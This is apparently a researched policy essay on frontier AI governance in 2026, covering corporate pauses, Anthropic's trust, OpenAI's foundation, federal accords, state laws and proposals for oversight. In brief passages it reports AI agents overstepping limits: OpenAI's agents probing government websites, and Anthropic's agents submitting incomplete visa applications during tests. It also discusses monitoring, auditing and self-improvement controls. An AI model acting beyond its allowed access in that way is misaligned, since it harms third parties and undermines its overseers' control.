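Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody else saw the original start date. It adds that Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the products it was selling arrived on time. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Investors didn't punish the company, whose shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

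Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could in principle confirm such a delay. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September, and Altman followed. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the companies are giving evaluators an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone, but they are consistent with a weaker claim, that a leading company will accept a short delay but won't promise an open-ended one. Anthropic also held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei says it lost a significant part of its lead by doing so. The November delay resembles the old pledge, since training has to wait until safeguards are good enough, but Anthropic now decides what is good enough when the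 time comes, without thresholds published in advance. Amodei still says the company would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely, but he hasn't specified what would convince him.

### Did any government require them?

No government is known to have ordered any of the pauses between August and November. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House accord later that month committed companies to auditors and internal controls, but not to a slower pace. Amodei has since asked for regulators who could block training, which suggests that they do not clearly have that power now. The June export controls, which *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan,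 2026) calls a "White House shutdown", restricted finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

Officials may have influenced the later pauses without ordering them. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies, and Emil Michael had publicly defended export controls as a way to discipline developers. OpenAI had an obvious reason to act quickly after its agents probed the government's websites. No public evidence shows that concern about the government decided the matter, but if it contributed, it made the companies more cautious. This is the opposite of what we would expect under the strongest version of the state-pressure argument, which holds that a company will not slow down when its government wants it to go faster.

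### Does military use lower the standard of safety?

In April 2025 the AI Now Institute published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, in which Khlaaf and Myers West make a different argument about how the pursuit of military advantage weakens safety. The paper focuses on risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone has to act. During the Cold War, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop methods for setting them. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks, and a democratic society should then decide which to accept.

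Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and AI safety organisations have made such a decision about AI themselves, because nobody else has. These groups justify adopting AI quickly by citing a race with China or the possible extinction of humanity. They also borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but give them looser meanings. The armed forces then put general-purpose models into critical systems without the proof of reliability they would demand from other equipment. Military standards can influence civilian ones, so the lower standard may spread. The two researchers add that unreliable models would make America less secure by giving adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

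In this account the developers are partly to blame for the state's lower standards, whereas in most versions of the absorption argument the state corrupts the developers. Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed is good evidence that the race with China can lower a military's standards. The claim that developers share the blame fits 2026 less well. Anthropic refused to let Claude run lethal autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the model too unreliable, so in that dispute the developer wanted the stricter standard.

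Some safety advocates also reject the reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West attribute to them. Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 article *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years. It argues that the burden of safety rules would be so small by comparison that they might not slow America down at all. Someone who believes this has no need to lower safety thresholds to stay ahead of China.

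The best reply to the AI Now paper is an earlier work, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024). Karnofsky argues that AI companies can't yet copy the methods of mature industries such as nuclear power, because the key risks are poorly understood and research good enough to support such methods could easily take decades. He would rather companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. On this view, insisting on nuclear standards now would leave us without working standards for years while the technology kept advancing.

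Version 3.0 is an awkward test of this approach, because the main change was to remove the part that could have stopped the company. Karnofsky would call that learning from a mistake. His argument is persuasive for dangers that no one yet knows how to measure, such as how much a model would help a bioterrorist, but less so for military equipment. If an army wants a model to pick out targets in drone footage, engineers can specify the task, count the errors and compare them with a limit set by someone accountable to the public. If they can't, Khlaaf and Myers West have a good case that the army shouldn't use the model for that purpose.

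## Can a company's own governance resist a government?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each also given a separate body the power to choose directors, partly to keep commercial pressure from deciding safety questions. A government, however, can threaten people with prosecution as well as financial loss.

### Public benefit status

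Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

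This status protects directors if investors complain that caution has cost them money, but it doesn't let the public insist on caution. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Judges will normally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve it. Owners can also abandon the status. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had stopped being one by May 2024.

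### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic thought public benefit status was too weak by itself. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company explained that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic therefore created a trust to act as a stockholder with no financial interest. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which earns nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

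Anthropic designed the trust to restrain investors. Its example of the trust's value was that leaders would test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The 2023 account mentions national security risks among the harms AI might cause, but it doesn't discuss a government that wants a safeguard removed.

Some critics doubted that the trust could restrain even investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and defended this as prudent for an experiment. The prospectus gives the founders more power, because a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes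 on general matters. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a stronger check on outside investors than on the people who run Anthropic.

### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited its talks with both offices. Elon Musk was suing over the plan and former employees were campaigning against it, so the attorneys general were probably not the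 only cause of the reversal.

In October 2025 the two officials allowed a revised restructuring on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, too little to control it by ordinary voting. But it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Under the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors must weigh those interests even in safety and security decisions.

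The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it promised California it would stay in the state.

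These terms are a clear case of a state strengthening a company's governance. OpenAI had planned to weaken the nonprofit's control, but it ended up with a promise that an outside official can enforce. The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation is unlikely to overrule the company often. At the start, the only director who didn't sit on both boards was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the chair, who were not on the company's board.

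### An order to remove a safeguard

Suppose a federal department orders a developer to remove the filter that stops its model from helping to attack power grids, so that a military unit can use the model. The department cites a statute, and the company's lawyers think a court might uphold the order.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation with no trust or foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
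| Who could refuse | Chief executive and board | Chief executive and board; the foundation's safety committee | Chief executive and board |
| On what authority | Duty to balance profit with public benefit | Duty to consider only the mission; the committee's power to halt a release | Duty to balance profit with public benefit |
| Who could replace a board that gave in | The trust, for most seats | The foundation, for every seat | Shareholders |

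At Anthropic, Dario Amodei would make the decision first, as he did in February 2026, and the board could then support or overrule him. The trustees could do neither, because the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the directors gave in, the trustees could replace most of them, and the new directors could then tell management to resist. This would probably take days or weeks, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export order last June.

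OpenAI's safety committee could act faster, because it can block a release without replacing anyone. It could find the model too dangerous to deploy without the filter, and the directors could support that decision without worrying about lost revenue. At a public benefit corporation with neither a trust nor a foundation, resistance would depend on the chief executive and the board, and shareholders who wanted the government's business could vote the directors out.

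The personal risks of refusing depend on whether the order is legally valid. If the department were only asking for a contract term, directors who refused would face little risk, since Delaware judges rarely punish an honest business decision that loses money. But directors who knowingly make a company break a valid law violate their duty of loyalty, even if they do it for humanity's sake, and no charter can exempt them from damages for that. Executives could also go to prison, for up to a year under the Defense Production Act and up to 20 years for wilfully breaking export law. The trustees and the safety committee would be less directly involved in the violation, but a committee member who ordered staff to defy a valid order might also be at legal risk.

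Directors can challenge the order in court, with much less risk if the company complies in the meantime or persuades a judge to suspend the order. They can also resign, which avoids liability but leaves the decision to someone else.

A state attorney general could sue OpenAI's foundation directors if they neglected safety, while federal officials might punish them for refusing federal demands. A valid federal order would override the promises OpenAI made to the state attorneys general, but a purchasing demand from the Pentagon would not, so the company could cite those promises as a reason to decline it.

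### Former security officials in the boardroom

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people with national security careers a role in their governance. In June 2024 OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, on its board and its safety committee. Anthropic's trust added Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, in June 2025, a few weeks before the company announced its Pentagon contract. That August Anthropic formed an advisory council on national security, whose members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defence.

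Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, says the board's safety and risk committee consists of Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Some people see these appointments as capture. Someone who has spent a career in security agencies may regard the military as a natural customer, hope to return to government, or run an organisation that depends on the government's goodwill. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance files, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights.

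Critics also worry about who sits on Anthropic's trust. Two of the first five trustees had left by spring 2024. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went to the government's AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left over a possible conflict of interest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the company might not replace them with experts on AI safety. Later appointees include Fontaine, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the former central banker Ben Bernanke. Zvi thinks the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

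One reason to appoint former security officials is competence, since they understand some of the problems frontier developers face. State-backed hackers want to steal model weights, and few people know more about such hackers than a former head of the NSA. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, the trust's chair said Fontaine's experience would help the company with the effect of powerful AI on global security. Anthropic cited governments' rapid adoption of AI when it appointed Cuéllar. A former official may also be better at telling which threats from a government are serious.

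Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while Fontaine was on its trust, Liddell was on its board and former officials were on its council. This is the strongest evidence against simple capture. Seventeen other former security officials later supported the company in court. A career in government evidently doesn't make someone loyal to whichever administration is in power. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract with Nakasone on its board, but several other companies accepted similar terms, so his presence doesn't explain much about OpenAI's decision.

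A milder form of capture is harder to rule out. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, and advisers with security backgrounds may have helped make such work seem normal. Outsiders can't check this without records of what those advisers recommended.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its conflict with the government to prospective shareholders. Its prospectus covers Trump's order to stop using its models, the supply-chain designation and the June export controls, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" and that similar actions could follow. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico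 report, it also warned that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff.

Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over a known risk that the company left out. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, counts more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Including a warning about selective enforcement therefore doesn't mean the company expects it. The February and June actions are better evidence because they had already happened.

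Anthropic also warned, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if that hurt shareholders in the near term. Its prospectus says that some decisions may conflict even with long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These warnings give Anthropic some legal protection if it later refuses a government demand at great expense, because its shareholders will have been warned before they bought.

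Zvi thought the filing understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Five weeks later, the company announced a delay to its next model, which fits his reading.

### Do public shareholders make refusal harder?

Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's board for refusing a government. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' single share outvotes all the others on everything else. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote". The article also notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the founders' share. A government that wanted to change Anthropic's course through its owners would have to persuade or frighten the founders.

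A public listing makes lawsuits easier to bring. In a private public benefit corporation, shareholders need at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue over the balance between profit and public purpose. In a listed one, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported investors expected, 2 per cent of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so many more investors can now sue. Some might argue that refusing a government's demand cost them too much, and others that the company gave in too easily. Either case would be hard to win because judges defer to directors.

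Money is probably a stronger constraint than votes or lawsuits. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic put at risk in February was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the contract was worth about one day's sales. An export order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 18 days, the length of time Fable was offline in June, would cost the company about $3.3 billion in revenue.

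Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of these costs are fixed, while the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models. A long interruption could therefore threaten its ability to pay. But Anthropic made most of these commitments before it had public shareholders. It also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and selling shares gives it a larger reserve for a dispute.

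The same share structure would limit a government that became an investor. Trump has said he might take stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have about 5 per cent of the votes on general matters and no say over the directors the trust elects. To get more control, it would have to negotiate special rights with the company, and it could use its power over export licences as leverage.

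## Can government involvement strengthen safety commitments?

When Delaware and California approved OpenAI's restructuring, they left the company with promises it can't drop on its own. A government could do the same for other safety commitments by making them mandatory. This would help most where competition is the problem, because a law can also bind a developer's rivals. But much of what the US government did about frontier AI in 2026 created no duties.

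### Voluntary measures

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing that version after the industry and David Sacks objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

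The order is mainly about computer security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists hardening government and private systems against attack as one of the order's aims. A month's notice can help with that, because defenders can use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It helps less with dangers that take longer to measure. For example, a laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen can last more than a month.

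The order instructs federal agencies, so a developer that declines a test breaks no law, though it may worry about export controls. Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Early testing also creates a conflict of interest. The National Security Agency tests new models and has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that does both might rather keep a dangerous capability than see the developer remove it, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

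The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers training as well as release. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
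2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is the most useful addition, since developers otherwise judge their own tests. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, or agree to a narrow test.

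The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". The accord may still have some indirect legal force. In its text, the companies declared that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). If a company never hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that it had deceived its customers. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic might sue if it misdescribed its controls. Nobody has tested either argument, and a word like "robust", which the accord uses to describe internal controls, would give a company plenty of room to defend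 itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The White House said the group didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. But the leaders had already warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

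So far, they have mainly focused on how developers report incidents. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also rejected the idea that a company can blame an autonomous system: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Force can recommend a reporting duty, but imposing a general one would probably require a statute or a rule from an agency with the necessary authority.

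Michael's role in building the reporting system could discourage frank reports. He has defended export controls as a way to keep developers in line, so a company that finds a jailbreak in its own model might hesitate to tell him. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't license them, and can avoid a penalty for an unintentional error if they report it within ten days. A similar system for AI could send reports to a technical office and limit how other agencies use them.

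### Duties in state and European law

California's SB 53 makes some safety commitments legally binding. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so they have a reason to put more ambitious commitments elsewhere. Zvi takes Anthropic's separate compliance document as a sign that companies will submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real". If they do, the law can enforce only the less ambitious framework.

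New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits as well as disclosure and reporting. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), California has since created a process for validating AI auditors. This could make such audits harder to game.

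The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The size of the penalties matters because the companies are so large. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A small fine can still hurt a company's reputation or help investors to sue. But if a developer thought a safeguard would delay it by weeks, the American fines alone would not persuade it to comply.

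These laws also do little to protect limits on military use.

### When Washington removes a duty

Federal involvement can also weaken commitments that states have made, or are trying to make, binding. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier AI. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

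Congress could go further by overriding state laws, which is known as preemption. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep state laws that are more protective. A Senate draft would combine preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

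Preemption does not have to weaken safety. Fifty different reporting systems would waste effort, and a federal agency can see classified intelligence that a state can't. The result depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The House bill's original wording would replace an enforceable state audit with whatever the federal regulator managed to do, whereas a federal minimum would add to existing protections.

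A federal law has become more likely since November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the new majority hasn't agreed on what to do, and Trump can veto a bill.

### What the developers are asking for

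OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal legislation, but they disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, argues that democratic governments, not private companies, must ultimately determine the rules. OpenAI wants large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department's testing office would also have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.

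The office could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan, objects that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on the office's staffing. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The plan would let the office skip minor updates, but a small team could still miss important releases. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to wait until the evaluation was finished, but an underfunded or hostile office could then delay a harmless model indefinitely.

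In June, Anthropic also published a plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would require risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. The plan would also let the government block risky models. It goes well beyond the White House accord, which lets the company choose its own auditor.

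Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. On 30 November he turned the domestic part into five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes them: risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally; independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor; and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

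The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Suppose a company could train a new generation every four months with its latest model's help. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model for AI research, people would have most of a generation to study the model first. But the company could keep using its older models while it waited, so the rule would slow progress by less than 90 days per generation.

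Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the essay doesn't give governments a specific role, or explain who would check the thresholds and what would happen to a company that ignored them.

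Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

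This is more precise than "dangerous capability", but it has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. The score depends on which text the testers use and how the model divides it into pieces. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator would at least need to use its own secret test text and combine the score with tests of what the model can do.

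| Proposal | Who would check | Power to stop a model | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Federal testing office and outside auditors | None | Overridden |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent evaluators and a federal agency | Yes | Overridden only if the federal rules are at least as strict |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Yes, for both training and release | Mostly kept |
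| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not specified | No enforcer named | Not addressed |

Agreements between developers also have a legal problem that only the government can solve. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to pace AI development. In its June plan, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that companies can work together on safety. A statute could provide that certainty, or set the pace itself so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

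### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers typically see a finished model for a limited time, but an evaluator embedded at the developer could read internal messages, watch a training run and notice that a team had skipped a test. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

So far, each AI company decides what evaluators may see, and it could use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold more than it needs to. A law could guarantee evaluators access to specified records, punish those who leak secrets, and prevent the company from dismissing those who report a problem.

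An evaluator who answered to the Pentagon could learn how to remove a safeguard as well as whether it works. One from a civilian regulator or an independent organisation would be safer, particularly if the law barred them from sharing what they learn for military purposes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

When companies ask for regulation, critics suspect them of wanting rules that suit their own interests. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state regulation. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

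Such thresholds address the complaint about small start-ups well, but they only partly address a related one from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He argues that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling Amodei's November plan "Skynet with a press office". Even with thresholds, a challenger with enough money to train a frontier model would have to build the kind of compliance department that Anthropic already has.

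The charge of capture is easier to judge by asking whom each proposal would burden. Amodei's waiting period would probably burden the leading developer most, because it has the strongest model to hold back. Anthropic is often in that position, so capture is a poor explanation for the proposal. The charge fits better with OpenAI's June request to override state laws in favour of a federal tester, since the company would gain a single set of rules from a tester that couldn't block its models. Both companies may sincerely want their plans, but lawmakers can judge what the plans contain without settling that.

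Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The June export controls show why a power to block training would need published criteria and quick court review.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes limits on the race but doesn't want the head of the company that is winning it to set the pace. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the need to trust developers' promises about such systems, though officials would still have to define superintelligence and detect attempts to build it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

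### Would public ownership help?

The first argument for a public stake is fairness. If a few companies come to earn much of the economy's income, citizens who own part of them will share in it. Altman's idea of a five per cent public share in the leading developers would give them such a stake. It would do little for safety by itself, because a small shareholder can't make a company keep a promise.

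Ownership could even make the government a worse regulator. Investors expected Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion, which would make a five per cent stake worth $75 billion. If an order to stop training cut the share price by a tenth, the Treasury would lose $7.5 billion on paper. Officials would have a financial reason to let the training continue. They might also favour companies in which the government held a stake over rivals with better safeguards. A fund that is independent of the regulators would reduce this conflict of interest, but ministers would still care about the value of the stake.

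In November 2025, Sacks ruled out a federal rescue of AI companies, saying that if one major developer failed, others would take its place. A government that owned a large share of a developer would find it harder to let that developer fail.

A "golden share", which gives a government a veto over particular decisions, would be more useful for protecting commitments. The U.S. government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 that lets the president block steps such as moving the company's headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could prevent it from weakening its safety framework without the government's consent. But the government could consent whenever it wanted a safeguard removed, so a golden share would protect only the commitments the current administration liked.

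Supporters of public AI, such as the security technologist Bruce Schneier, have argued for models built for the public and politically accountable to it, as an alternative to corporate ones. A public laboratory could give regulators their own expertise and agencies a model that doesn't depend on a private supplier. But it wouldn't change private developers' safety commitments, and its own models would need safeguards against misuse by the government that paid for them.

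### A single government project

Full nationalisation could put all frontier development into one project, which would do the most to end the race between American companies. Nobody would have to cut a safety test short because a domestic competitor was about to release a model, and managers could move the best researchers onto the most urgent problems. But the race with China could get worse. The Chinese government might treat an American national project as a bid for military dominance and respond with a national project of its own. The American project's leaders would then face the same pressure that company executives face now.

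The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it outlasted the danger that justified it. American leaders began it largely because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

Centralisation could improve security, since the government would have fewer places to guard and could require clearances. Suppose five companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their most advanced model to spies. The chance of at least one theft would be about 67 per cent, so a single project would do better if its risk was below that. But foreign agencies would concentrate on it, and they would find everything in one place. Despite the Manhattan Project's strict military security, the physicist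 Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

The same secrecy would make it harder for employees and customers to hold developers to their promises. Both groups helped to strengthen OpenAI's surveillance clause because they knew about the contract and could object in public. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition, organised by Leo Szilard, that urged President Truman to restrict the use of the bomb. They had to send it through official channels, and it never reached him. Researchers in a classified AI project could face prison for doing what Google's employees did openly.

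Abuse of power is the most serious danger. A company that refuses to help with illegal surveillance can at least make the government look for another supplier and explain itself in court. If the government builds the model, it can instruct its own staff to help. The remaining checks would be Congress, the courts, and officials such as inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

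Hastings-Woodhouse's work on safeguards for such a project is therefore valuable even if nobody ever builds one. The safeguards would need to be in place before a project started, because critics would have little influence afterwards and conditions would be much harder to add once a president had sole control of the system. Congress could, for example, make part of the budget depend on outside tests, or require more than one branch of government to approve the most capable model before it is used.

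### Which promises gain from the state?

Safety frameworks could benefit most from government involvement, because competition has weakened them the most. Even a law that didn't specify every safeguard, but required each company to follow its published framework and get an outside body's approval before weakening it, would have made Anthropic's February 2026 change harder. Such a law might discourage companies from making bold promises, so it would also need to set a minimum standard for the frameworks.

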